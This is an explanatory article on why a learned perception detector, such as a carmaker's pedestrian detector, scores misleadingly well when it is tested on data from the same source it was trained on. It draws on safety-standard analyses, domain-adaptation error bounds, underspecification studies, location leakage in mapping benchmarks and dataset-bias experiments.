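# Circular testing of learned perception: when the same data defines and checks the behavior

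## How a dataset takes the place of a specification

Circular testing means testing a learned perception system on data from the same source as the data used to train it. A perception system turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as a truck ahead and a cyclist on the left. Engineers rarely program such a system rule by rule. They collect recordings, pay people to mark the right answers, and fit a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters) to the marked recordings. Usually nobody has written down what the system should do in every case, so the marked recordings serve as the specification. The engineers then test the system on more recordings from the same collection.

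### From recordings to a score

Suppose a carmaker needs a pedestrian detector for a car's front camera so that the car can brake for people in its way. The company's vehicles drive through three cities for several months, recording images. It picks 100,000 of these images and sends them to annotators, who follow a rulebook and draw a box around every pedestrian. The box, marked "pedestrian", is the *label*. Engineers often call labels ground truth, although an annotator can overlook someone or misread a shape. The dataset's *source* consists of the vehicles, routes, cameras, collection plan, category list, rulebook and annotators.

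*Supervised learning* fits a function to such pairs of input and label. The network receives an image and returns boxes, each with a confidence value. A formula called the loss measures the difference between these boxes and the annotators' boxes as a single number, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce that number. In symbols, training searches for a function f that makes the average of L(f(x), y) small over all training pairs, where x is an image, y its label and L the loss. The network gets no other definition of a pedestrian. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a catalog compiled at the supplier Bosch, points out that standard losses weight every example equally, although mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck.

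Before training, the engineers divide the images into three sets. They use a training set of, say, 70,000 images to adjust the network's parameters, and a validation set of 10,000 to compare versions of the network and decide when to stop training. They hold back the remaining 20,000 as a test set until the end, because a network can do well on images it has effectively memorized. Commonly, a program shuffles the whole collection and assigns images to the sets at random. The mathematics of test scores relies on this step because it treats training and test images as independent draws from one distribution.

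The usual score for a detector is *average precision*. An evaluation program pairs each of the detector's boxes with a labeled box and accepts the pair if the two overlap enough, often if the shared area is at least half of the total area they cover. A paired box is a hit, an unpaired box is a false detection, and an unpaired label is a miss. *Precision* is the share of the detector's boxes that are hits. *Recall* is the share of labeled pedestrians that the detector found. Both depend on the cut-off, which is the minimum confidence the engineers require before a box counts. Suppose the test set holds 10,000 labeled pedestrians. With a strict cut-off, the detector returns 5,000 boxes, of which 4,900 are hits, so precision is 98% and recall is 49%. With a loose cut-off, it returns 19,000 boxes, of which 9,500 are hits, so precision is 50% and recall is 95%. Average precision covers all the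 cut-offs by averaging precision over the whole range of recall, which gives a figure between 0 and 100.

The company's detector scores 88, a respectable result. The calculation uses only the detector's boxes and the annotators' boxes. A pedestrian whom no annotator marked affects the score only if the detector finds him, and the detection then counts as an error.

### Two checks that become one

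Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks that a finished product meets its specification (a statement of required behavior), from *validation*, which checks that the specification captures what people wanted. The validation set in machine learning is something different. An elevator door that closes in four seconds, as specified, passes verification but fails validation if four seconds is too short for someone with a walking frame. Timing the door will not reveal this problem.

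Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, describe the gap as the difference between what somebody stated and what they meant. In their thought experiment, an all-knowing observer sorts every combination of system, purpose and surroundings into valid and invalid, and writes the boundary down. Validation would then only require verification, because engineers would just have to compare their system with the written boundary. Nobody has such a boundary for public roads, and Poddey and colleagues think it would be too complex to handle anyway.

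With a random split, the engineers treat the labels as if they were that boundary. When they compare the detector's boxes with the test labels, they are verifying the detector, with the dataset as the specification. They have no other document to check the labels against, so they also have to use the same 88 as evidence that the detector finds pedestrians, which is a claim about validity.

Suppose annotators must skip anyone who is less than a third visible. In some images, only a child's head and shoulder appear between two parked vans, so the annotators draw no box. Such images end up in both the training set and the test set, because both are drawn at random from the same collection. A detector then loses points for boxing the child, because the box matches no label, but loses none for ignoring the child.

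### Why nobody writes down what a pedestrian is

It is hard to remedy this by writing a specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, ask what it would contain. Defining a pedestrian as "an upright human on foot" leaves out wheelchair users, people kneeling to tie a shoelace and toddlers on a parent's shoulders. If the definition is extended to include them, someone will think of another case. Even a perfect verbal definition would need translating into a rule about pixels. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories of this sort, and that people also need examples.

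Partial rules do exist. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which lets engineers reject a detection of a twelve-foot figure. This rule removes some false alarms but doesn't detect pedestrians. They also note that engineers can write a high-level requirement ("identify pedestrians") and specify carefully what data to collect. However, the rule that leads from any given image to the right answer remains unwritten.

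The lack of a precise specification is a problem for perception more than for machine learning in general. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) contrast perception with learned control, where engineers can typically express the desired properties mathematically. For perception, engineers can say at best that the component should detect all and only the elements that affect control decisions. The paper calls the training data an "implicit specification" of that requirement and concedes that neither the requirement nor the data is mathematically precise.

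Much of this rests on an argument by six engineers at Bosch and TÜV SÜD Automotive. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) starts with an airbag controller, which is much simpler than a camera. The controller cannot sense an accident directly, so its designers replace "accident" with "acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction". This rule is crude. In a case that came before Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag fired, and an accident followed. But the rule covers every possible sensor reading, and engineers can examine it before they build anything and ask what else might jolt a car that hard.

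Object recognition has no explicit rule to examine. Spanfelner and colleagues call its models *underspecified*: the designers know that every image has a right classification, but they have only a sample of classified images. Even thousands of hours of classified driving cover a small part of all possible situations, and nobody has specified the right output for images outside the collection. The learning algorithm fills in the rest after the developers have chosen the type of model and built much of the system. The paper illustrates the danger with a straight line that closely fits a few points from a sine curve, even though no slope and intercept can make a line match the whole curve.

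Spanfelner and colleagues call the trained system "correct by construction" with respect to the example data. Because those data are also the only source of acceptance criteria, tests can show that the system complies with the examples, but not that it meets the safety goals in general. Checking the network piece by piece doesn't help, since it shows only that each neuron computes as a neuron should. They proposed statistical tests of the whole system against an agreed rate of safety violations, followed by monitoring in the field. But someone must then argue separately that the test cases cover the dangerous inputs, and the training data cannot supply that argument.

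### What the safety standard takes for granted

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which means preventing harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. Under it, engineers identify hazards, set a safety goal for each, and refine the goals step by step into software requirements. They then test in the reverse order, checking each level of the finished product against the requirements for that level. This process is called the *V model* because diagrams of it show the requirements descending on one side and the tests rising on the other.

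Spanfelner and colleagues trace how one goal, preventing unintended activation of the emergency brake, is refined into requirements. A first refinement is that the brake must not activate if the system detects no obstacle. The next step would have to define "obstacle" in terms of sensor signals, and at about this point developers stop writing requirements and rely on data samples instead.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reviewed the software part of the standard requirement by requirement and found that its method depends on complete specifications, which components such as the pedestrian detector lack. A training set, they write, is "not an adequate substitute for a specification". It is a finite list of examples, with no guarantee that it represents the possibly infinite class of cases a specification would cover. Dangerous situations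 are often rare, so even a representative training set may contain few of them. Conditions can also change after the car goes on sale, making the training set less representative. Training does not count as verification either, because the procedure is designed to produce agreement with the training examples.

They also estimated what share of the standard's recommended verification and testing methods would still apply, judging each method separately and giving double weight to those the standard highly recommends.

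| Condition | Verification methods still applicable | Testing methods still applicable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

These figures are two researchers' judgments about methods, not direct measurements of how many faults would slip through. The table also treats the two handicaps separately, although a neural pedestrian detector has both. Still, in the right-hand column, an opaque network hardly hampers testing, while a missing specification removes about half of it because many test methods begin by deriving cases from requirements. Later standards deal more directly with test data, but they cannot supply the missing definition of a pedestrian.

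Abrecht and colleagues, however, call it "a virtue" of deep networks that they require no explicit specification, because this makes them suitable for problems nobody can specify in detail. If the carmaker had to wait for a complete definition of a pedestrian, it would never have a detector. Salay and colleagues largely agree. They suggest that perception may require machine learning, and that the standard should relax its demand for complete specifications in such cases.

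The reply is right about building the detector, but I don't think it applies to checking the detector. Abrecht and colleagues don't claim that it does; they say that testing suffers from the same incompleteness as the data. Learning lets the company develop the detector without a definition, but the company still needs some standard of correctness to judge the result, and the easiest one to use is the dataset it already has.

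A written specification does not guarantee the right behavior either. The airbag had one, and its makers implemented it correctly. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) makes the general point that formal methods can verify that the rules for a vehicle's behavior are consistent with one another, but whether those rules fit an open world needs separate validation. A written rule has the smaller advantage of being easier to review. A reviewer can read "acceleration above this value", think of potholes and object. It is much harder to look through 100,000 labeled images and notice which rule they imply about children between parked vans.

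### Intended, specified and implemented behavior

Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the possible failures with a diagram of three overlapping circles, taken from earlier work by Stellet and others. *Intended* behavior is what the people responsible want the system to do, whether or not they have written it down. *Specified* behavior is what the available specification requires. *Implemented* behavior is what the finished system does. In the running example, the company intends the detector to find the child between the vans, but the labels, which serve as the specification, require it to return nothing there, and the trained network returns nothing.

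A test against the labels compares the specified behavior with the implemented behavior, and in this scene the two agree perfectly. The failure is a mismatch between the intended and the specified behavior, which the test does not check. Even a network that agrees with the labels on the test set may behave unexpectedly on other inputs. Abrecht and colleagues note that two networks can perform equally well by their loss functions and still have completely different weaknesses.

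Poddey and colleagues consider this kind of result worse than no evidence. When engineers derive a test from the same simplified picture of the world that guided the design, the test can appear to confirm a wrong assumption, which they call a "misleading argument". Without a test result, a company would know it still had work to do, but after scoring an 88 it may well stop looking for problems.

A company cannot write down everything it wants from a pedestrian detector, so it collects labeled examples and trains the detector to agree with them. It then tests the detector on more examples from the same source, which makes the test circular. A good score shows that the detector agrees with the source, but the test does not check whether the source agrees with what the company wanted.

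## What a held-out test score proves

A little probability theory is enough to say exactly what a held-out test score proves. Average precision combines many cut-offs and is awkward to reason about, so suppose instead that the company's detector uses one fixed cut-off to classify each image as containing a pedestrian or not. Its output differs from the label on 200 of 10,000 test images, a *measured error* of 2%. To conclude that the detector will be wrong about 2% of the time on the road, the company has to make three inferences, from the test images to everything the source might have recorded, from the source's labels to the intended answers, and from the source's images to the ones the car will encounter in use.

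### From the test images to the source

Let D be the source's distribution, meaning the probability that its vehicles, routes and collection plan produce each possible image. Let L(x) be the label that the source's annotators give to image x (L no longer stands for the loss), and let f(x) be the detector's answer. The error on D is the probability that f(x) and L(x) differ on a new image drawn from D. The measured error estimates this probability, which nobody can observe directly.

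*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which a held-out test score is a sound estimate. The test data must be independent of the model, so the model must not have been trained on them. The test examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, gives a figure for "enough". In the form that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use, the chance that the measured error misses the error on D by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of test images. Let δ be the risk of a wrong conclusion that the company will accept. Setting 2·exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives

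ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

This is the *sampling term*, the allowance for luck in the choice of test images. For n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, it is the square root of ln(40)/20,000, which is about 0.0136, or 1.36 percentage points.

So the company can say, with 95% confidence, that the detector disagrees with the source's labels on between 0.64% and 3.36% of the images the source produces. This interval holds for a network of any size and for images of any kind, and calculating it doesn't require understanding how the network works. But it depends on the test images being independent, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that even an approximately independent sample is very difficult to get from anything as varied as road images. Neighboring frames of one drive are certainly not independent.

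### From the source to the road

The company also cares about two things the test did not involve: the intended answer F(x) for each image x, and the distribution P of images the car encounters in use.

If the detector's answer is wrong by the standard of F, either it differs from the label or it matches a label that is itself wrong. The probability of the first is the error on D. The probability of the second is at most the share of D on which L and F differ, which this report calls the *label disagreement*. On the source's images, the detector's error against F is therefore at most the error on D plus the label disagreement.

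Moving from the source to the road can change the detector's error against F by at most the *total variation distance* between P and D, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of images. This distance is 0% if the two distributions are identical and 100% if they have no images in common. To see why the bound holds, let A be the set of all images on which the detector is wrong by the standard of F. The error on the source's images is the probability that D gives to A, and the error in use is the probability that P gives to A, so the two errors can differ by at most the total variation distance. Mohri's lecture slides, *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*, make the same observation for yes-or-no errors.

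Together, with probability at least 1 − δ:

error in use ≤ measured error + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) + label disagreement + total variation distance.

The same steps in reverse show that the error in use may also be lower than the measured error by up to the sum of the three terms. Ben-David and colleagues prove a similar limit for a classifier trained in one domain and used in another. Their limit is looser because their measure of distance is twice the total variation distance. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that the tightness of such a limit depends on the distance between the two distributions and the distance between the two labeling functions.

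For the detector, suppose that the annotators and the company would disagree on 3% of the source's images and that the distance between source and road is 5%. Both figures are invented. The table adds up the terms, in percentage points at 95% confidence, for the original test set and for one a hundred times larger.

| | 10,000 test images | 1,000,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 2.00 | 2.00 |
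| Sampling term | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| Label disagreement | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Total variation distance | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Upper limit on the error in use | 11.36 | 10.14 |

The error in use may therefore be as high as about 11.4%, more than five times the measured error. Labeling another 990,000 images from the same source would be very expensive and would lower this limit only to about 10.1%, because only the sampling term depends on the number of test images.

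The derivation assumes that each image has one intended answer, which is doubtful for a blurred shape 150 meters away. It also assumes that P does not change. Abrecht and colleagues list reasons why it will: the seasons change, cameras age, and people start wearing and riding new things.

The 11.4% limit may well be too pessimistic in how it accounts for the distance. It allows for the detector failing on every image that is more common on the road than in the collection, but a decent detector will get many of them right.

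The effect of the label disagreement on the score depends on its cause, because the detector learned from the same annotators. If the 3% were random slips of the mouse, the detector would have learned little from them and would answer most of these images correctly. The test would count those correct answers as errors, so the score would understate the detector's accuracy. If the 3% instead come from the annotators' rule about people who are mostly hidden, the detector has learned the same rule, and the test counts no errors on these images.

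Sampling luck aside, the detector in the invented example must have repeated the annotators' mistake on at least a third of the disputed 3% of images. If it had given the intended answer on all of them, its measured error would be at least 3%, but it is only 2%.

Even an exact figure for the error in use would be an average. If children between parked vans appear in one road image in a thousand, missing every one of them adds 0.1 percentage points to a detector's error, far less than the sampling term. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, object to this averaging because the usual test, like the usual loss, weights all examples equally, so a system with 99% accuracy may have severe weaknesses in the remaining 1%.

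### Why the dataset cannot supply the missing terms

No method lets the company work out the label disagreement and the distance using only the data it already has. The reason doesn't depend on any detail of machine learning.

Two companies could have identical files, with the same images, labels, trained detector and 200 disagreements. The first company sells its cars in the three cities where it recorded, and its rulebook for annotators expresses exactly what it wants. The second sells its cars in mountain towns and wants them to brake for children who are mostly hidden. The label disagreement is zero for the first company but not for the second, and the distances differ too. Any calculation that uses only the files gives both companies the same figure, so that figure is wrong for at least one of them.

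The second company could record unlabeled images in mountain towns to get a sample from P. But Ben-David and colleagues note that nobody can accurately estimate the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions from finite samples, because it takes into account every possible set of images. They replace it with a measure that considers only the sets on which two classifiers of a given type could disagree. An engineer can approximate this measure by training a classifier to tell the source's images from the road's. If the classifier does no better than chance, the two distributions are close by this measure.

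The substitute adds a term to the limit, λ, which is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the given type can achieve on source and target. If λ is large, no classifier of that type does well on both, so a good result on the source is little evidence of a good result on the target. Finding out whether λ is small requires correct answers for the target, which the company doesn't have.

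*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses a simple construction to show that λ is not an artifact of the proof and that a cleverer method could not do without it. Points lie along a line at tiny, equal intervals. The source produces only the odd-numbered points, whose correct label is always 0, and the target produces only the even-numbered points, whose correct label is always 1. The available classifiers are thresholds, which assign 1 to points below some position and 0 to points above it.

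A threshold that fits the source answers 0 practically everywhere. A fresh test set from the source gives it a perfect score, and on the target it is wrong almost every time. Nothing in the unlabeled data warns of this. The two sets of points interleave so finely that the measurable distance between them is close to zero, and finer steps make it smaller still. The rule that connects points with answers doesn't even change between the two places, since no point ever has two different answers. (The total variation distance is 100%, because the two sets share no points, but only someone who already knew both distributions could say so.)

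The paper uses constructions of this kind to prove that a constant labeling rule and a small measurable distance are not enough for any learning algorithm to guarantee success without labeled examples from the target. The theorem is about learning, but the threshold's perfect score shows that the limit also applies to a tester with the same data.

The construction is artificial, since real images are not interleaved points. Detectors trained in one city often do work in another. But people can expect this because of what they know about cities, cameras and pedestrians, and the test score gives no further reason to expect it.

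### Overfitting and reuse are separate problems

Engineers who distrust a test score usually suspect one of two other faults, *overfitting* or reuse of the test set. An overfitted network has fitted the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones, which a held-out test set is meant to reveal. If a team tests many versions of its detector on the same test set and keeps the best, it has partly selected for luck, and the test data are no longer independent of the model.

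Reusing the test set makes the sampling term too small. If the company tests k detectors that it fixed in advance and reports the best, it can correct for this by replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(2k/δ). With 1,000 detectors and 10,000 images, the term grows from 1.36 to 2.30 points. The correction fails when each new version depends on earlier scores. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes this pattern in machine learning competitions, where teams submit a model, see its score on a fixed holdout set, and submit again.

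In practice the damage seems to be modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than one hundred Kaggle competitions. In each, participants repeatedly measured their progress on one holdout set, while a separate test set, used only once, determined the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings gave, "somewhat surprisingly", little evidence of substantial overfitting. Abrecht and colleagues are more cautious, citing work in which information leaked through repeated evaluation did not necessarily lead to the wrong choice of model but could still make the performance figure unreliable.

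If the company locks the test set away, opens it once, and deletes it afterwards, the sampling term is exactly right, but the label disagreement and the distance are as large as before. A second locked test set from the same source would confirm the first result but have the same defect. For the same reason, the Kaggle comparison is reassuring only about reuse. When both test sets come from one source, agreement between them is not evidence about performance on data from any other source.

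Freiesleben and Zezulka make this distinction using terms from psychological testing. Overuse of test data threatens *internal validity*, which is whether the score correctly measures the expected error on the given problem. *Content validity* is whether the problem represents the task people care about, and *external validity* is whether the result holds for other versions of the task. Inferring either of these from the score requires additional assumptions, which need their own evidence. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, likewise lists overfitting to benchmarks and poor transfer to the real world as two complaints.

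### Equal scores, different behavior

If two detectors have the same measured error on the same images and are intended for the same roads, the sum of terms gives the same upper limit on their error in use. Their actual errors may still differ greatly.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain, so the data and the training method together don't determine which model comes out. The engineers at Bosch and TÜV SÜD had used the same word differently in 2012, for a task whose right answers nobody had written out in full.

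One of their experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and ResNet-50, a common network for classifying images. They trained 50 copies of the network that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices during training. The copies performed practically the same on ImageNet's ordinary test images, with an accuracy of 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points. On pixelated images, their average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation between copies rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times the spread on ordinary images. A copy one standard deviation above the average got about 22% of the pixelated images right and a copy one standard deviation below it got about 17%, although the ordinary test gave no reason to prefer either.

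Underspecification explains only part of this result. All 50 copies lost more than 50 points, so the change of images caused the fall in the average. The upper limit allows a fall that large, because pixelated images are so rare among ordinary photographs that the distance between the two distributions is close to 100%. Underspecification appears in the spread of the copies' scores. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish it from structural mismatch, where the training data favor the wrong behavior. The missing labels for the child between the vans are an example of such a mismatch.

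Uniform pixelation is an artificial disturbance, and 2.4 points is small compared with the overall collapse in performance. But the experiment changed only the random seed, which engineers would not normally consider a design decision. The 2022 journal version lists other fields where the same team found underspecification: medical imaging, language processing, genomics, and the prediction of clinical risk from health records.

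*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) extends the point to ordinary comparisons between models. It builds on work by Christodoulou and colleagues, who estimated that in medical imaging, 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers (on outlining structures in an image) had a more than 5% probability of making a false claim of superiority. That estimate left out variation from random seeds. If two runs of the same network can differ significantly, a significant difference between two different networks may also come from the seeds. The 2025 paper adds a term for this variation and finds in simulations that researchers need stronger evidence to claim that one model beats another. The work is preliminary by its own account, takes the size of the seed effect from earlier studies, and concerns medical images. For the carmaker, it means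 that the sampling term covers luck in the choice of test images but not in the training run. The score applies only to the trained network that was tested, so the company has to test again if it retrains the detector, even with the same data and settings.

D'Amour and colleagues concluded that tests under deliberately changed conditions, which they call stress tests, should determine whether a model is credible. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) builds on this idea by mathematically defining the smallest stress test that distinguishes between two models that agree on all the observed data. Such a test can show engineers where two equally good detectors disagree, but someone still has to know which answer the company wants when one detector reports a pedestrian and the other reports an empty road.

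## Test data recorded together with the training data

When the carmaker's program shuffles its 100,000 images before splitting them, frames from a single drive end up in both the training set and the test set. The training set may show a crossing at one moment and the test set the same crossing half a second later. Even if the company keeps each drive in one set, both sets show the same streets through the same cameras. The detector can get some test images right by relying on features specific to those streets and cameras, which won't help it on a street that nobody recorded.

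Researchers made MNIST, for years a standard benchmark for digit recognition, by mixing two sources that had been separate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had released a collection of handwritten digits in which two thousand Census Bureau employees wrote the training examples and five hundred high school students wrote the test examples. According to the book chapter *Datasets*, the researchers shuffled the two groups together and split the result again. Both sets then had the same mixture of writers, as the mathematics of test scores requires, but the new test no longer measured how well a network trained on one group could read the handwriting of another.

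### The same streets in both sets

The effect of shared places is easiest to measure in *online mapping*, where software maps the road around the car (lane dividers, road edges, pedestrian crossings) from current sensor data. The purpose is to avoid needing a stored map, which someone would have to keep up to date.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) examined the two datasets researchers use most for this task. nuScenes contains 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, covering about 5 square kilometers, and Argoverse 2 contains 1,000 drives in six US cities, covering 17 square kilometers. The recording vehicles passed the same spots repeatedly, so many validation and test samples lie within 5 meters of a training sample. The paper then divided the same data by location.

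| Samples within 5 m of a training sample | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set, original split | 79.4% | 45.0% |
| Test set, original split | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| Validation set, split by place | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Test set, split by place | 1.1% | 0.0% |

The datasets were split by time so that frames from one drive would not end up in two sets. This works well for detecting and tracking moving objects, which the datasets were mainly designed for, because the cars and pedestrians at a crossing are different when the recording vehicle returns a day later. The road edge is still in the same place, however, so it can appear in both the training and test data.

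A network can therefore memorize which map belongs to a particular building or traffic sign, recall it at test time and shift it slightly to fit. This amounts to locating the car on a stored map, which online mapping is supposed to make unnecessary. In one nuScenes example, the network MapTR correctly drew the edge of a side road that no camera image showed, and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. MapTR uses only the images from a single moment, so it could not have taken either from earlier in the drive. When trained on the data split by place, the same network failed to draw them.

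Such examples leave some doubt because, as Lilja and colleagues concede, a network might infer a hidden line from the width of the road or from the annotators' habits. The scores are stronger evidence. For the new split, the researchers drew regions by hand within the same cities, put 70% of the samples in the training set, and kept the mix of neighborhoods, weather and times of day similar across the sets. They then retrained the published methods and measured average precision, counting a predicted line as correct if it lay close enough to the annotated one.

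Every method's score fell sharply, by an average of more than 35 points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2. MapTRv2, a successor to MapTR, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes when using camera images alone, and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Adding lidar, which measures distances with laser light, did not prevent the drop. When Lilja and colleagues held out whole cities or districts instead, MapTRv2 averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

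In another experiment, Lilja and colleagues trained on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives as researchers usually use, while keeping the amount of training about the same. This raised MapTRv2's validation score by as much as 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the split by place. A team that knew only the first result would reasonably conclude that it should record more densely, even though the additional frames barely improved performance on streets the network hadn't seen.

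Separating the test streets from the training streets also weakened some published design advice. An earlier study of MapTR had found that a method called GKT worked best for *lifting*, the step that converts the camera's view into a view from above. In the repeat on nuScenes, GKT scored higher than BEVFormer on the original split, 48.8 to 47.8, but lower on separate streets, 19.0 to 20.6. Lilja and colleagues consider the differences too small to say which method is better. Training the network to estimate depth as well had raised MapTRv2's score from 56.6 to 59.8 on the original nuScenes split. On separate streets it brought no significant improvement, and on Argoverse 2 the score was 48.8 with or without it.

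The original scores are still informative for a shuttle bus that only drives on those 5 square kilometers, where 72.7 may be the right order of magnitude. The distance between source and road in the error limit is small for that shuttle, but large for a car sold across a continent.

Pedestrian detection is less exposed to this problem than mapping because pedestrians move, but statues, posters and advertising columns stay put. A detector may learn that one column on one corner is not a person. If the test set comes from the same corner, the detector will classify that column correctly even if it cannot tell other columns from people.

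### Recognizing the dataset

Images from one source have more in common than streets. In 2011, Torralba and Efros devised a game called "Name That Dataset" to test how recognizable a source is. They mixed images from 12 widely used datasets and trained a classifier to assign each image to the dataset it came from. The classifier did far better than guessing, which it could not have done if every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world. The game is a practical version of the method for comparing source and road by training a classifier to tell their images apart.

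Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three much larger collections. YFCC holds 100 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. CC holds 12 million images from the wider web and DataComp holds a billion, each paired with text. Liu and He trained a network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. The network identified the right collection for 84.7% of the test images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

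As a control, Liu and He gave the network the same task with three sets drawn at random from YFCC. It could memorize small training sets, but its accuracy on new images stayed at chance, about 33%. The network in the main experiment must therefore have found real differences between the collections. When Liu and He blurred the collections' images, added noise or changed the colors, accuracy mostly stayed above 75%. They took this as a sign that the network relied on more than technical traces such as image compression.

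Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) dispute that conclusion in *What Are We Really Measuring?*. The three collections contain images of different sizes, and a network needs all its inputs at one size. Resizing leaves faint traces that depend on the original size, and the blurring and noise don't reliably remove them. These traces would explain why a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% in Liu and He's experiments and easily beat the volunteers.

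Saleknia and Sabokrou tested the idea by giving three trained networks computer-generated textures that showed no objects. Of 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, they assigned about half to CC. In a second experiment, the researchers shrank every image to 112 pixels a side before enlarging it to the usual 224, which disturbed the traces and lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%. In a third experiment, networks that saw only the difference between each image and a resized copy scored 88% to 89%, higher than on the images themselves.

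These experiments show convincingly that the networks can use traces of resizing, but not how much of the 84.7% depends on them. The textures contained no other cues the networks could use. Shrinking an image also removes detail about its content, and a difference image keeps sharp edges, so the outlines of objects may remain visible. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, reduced the images from the same three collections to object outlines alone and still got 73.2%.

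The resizing objection hardly applies to another experiment by Zeng and colleagues. They had a vision-language model (a network that takes images and produces text) write a one-sentence caption for each image, and trained a classifier on the captions alone. It identified the right collection 63.8% of the time, and 66.1% with longer captions. Because captions contain no pixels, resizing could have affected these results only if the captioning model described small, blurred images differently.

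The critics also find that some difference in content remains between the collections. They sorted the images into three groups by visual content, without using the names of the collections, and then paired each group with a collection so that as many images as possible matched. This placed 46.95% of the images in the right collection. The figure may well understate the difference, since the three most obvious groups need not coincide with the collections even if their content differs. Among the images that matched, YFCC stood out for outdoor scenes, CC for people, interiors and clothing, and DataComp for product pictures and graphics. Zeng and colleagues had likewise found outdoor scenes prominent in YFCC and digital graphics in DataComp.

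So the collections differ in what they show, though probably by much less than 84.7% suggests. Whether the differences come from content or from image processing matters less for testing a detector than for studying what photographs show. A detector can exploit a trace of resizing as easily as a typical background, and a test set from the same source will contain either one.

### When the source predicts the answer

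A recognizable source can make a test score too high when a dataset combines several sources and some show pedestrians more often than others. If all the carmaker's images come from one type of camera, its traces appear in images with and without pedestrians, so they cannot help the detector distinguish the two. But suppose one recording car, with a slightly older camera, worked mostly downtown, and another mostly on highways. Images with traces of the older camera would then be more likely to show a pedestrian. A random split would reproduce this pattern in the test set, and a detector that relied on it would score higher.

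In medicine, such mixtures are common because researchers pool scans from several hospitals. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite work by Wachinger and colleagues in which a classifier could tell with 71.5% accuracy which dataset a brain scan came from.

Early in the pandemic, developers of networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays often took images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another, so a network could find the infected patients by recognizing the collection. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on data of this kind. The networks performed very well on held-out X-rays from the same sources and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers also found that areas outside the lungs influenced the networks' answers, including the letters that mark the left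 or right side of the body.

Overfitting could not explain this result, because the shortcut also worked on new images from the same hospitals. Only tests on X-rays from other hospitals could reveal the shortcut.

### Testing on someone else's data

A dataset from another organization changes the places, the sensors and the collection plan all at once. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested 3D car detectors, which estimate each car's size and position, on driving datasets they had not been trained on. Accuracy dropped drastically, mainly because cars differ in size between regions. A detector trained on German cars had also learned their dimensions, and a correction based on the average size of cars in the new region recovered much of the loss.

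A German test set could not have exposed this assumption, because its cars had the same typical dimensions as the training cars. Correcting it also required information about American cars that the German recordings did not contain.

Larger and more varied collections have not removed the problem. Torralba and Efros had found that a model trained to recognize cars in one dataset often did poorly on another. Liu and He ran a comparable experiment with six modern image collections. The collections share no labels, so Liu and He used a training task that needs none and compared the networks' losses. On each collection, the network trained on that collection did best. A network trained on a mixture of all six, with the total number of images unchanged, had the lowest average loss. Mixing sources therefore helps, but the experiment measured general image features rather than the detection of anything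 in particular.

Even a small difference in how people select images can matter. ImageNet's images came largely from searches on Flickr. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt the dataset by searching only the captions of LAION, a very large collection of web images. Within each category, the original photographs resembled one another much more than the new ones did, and networks trained on ImageNet performed significantly worse on the new version.

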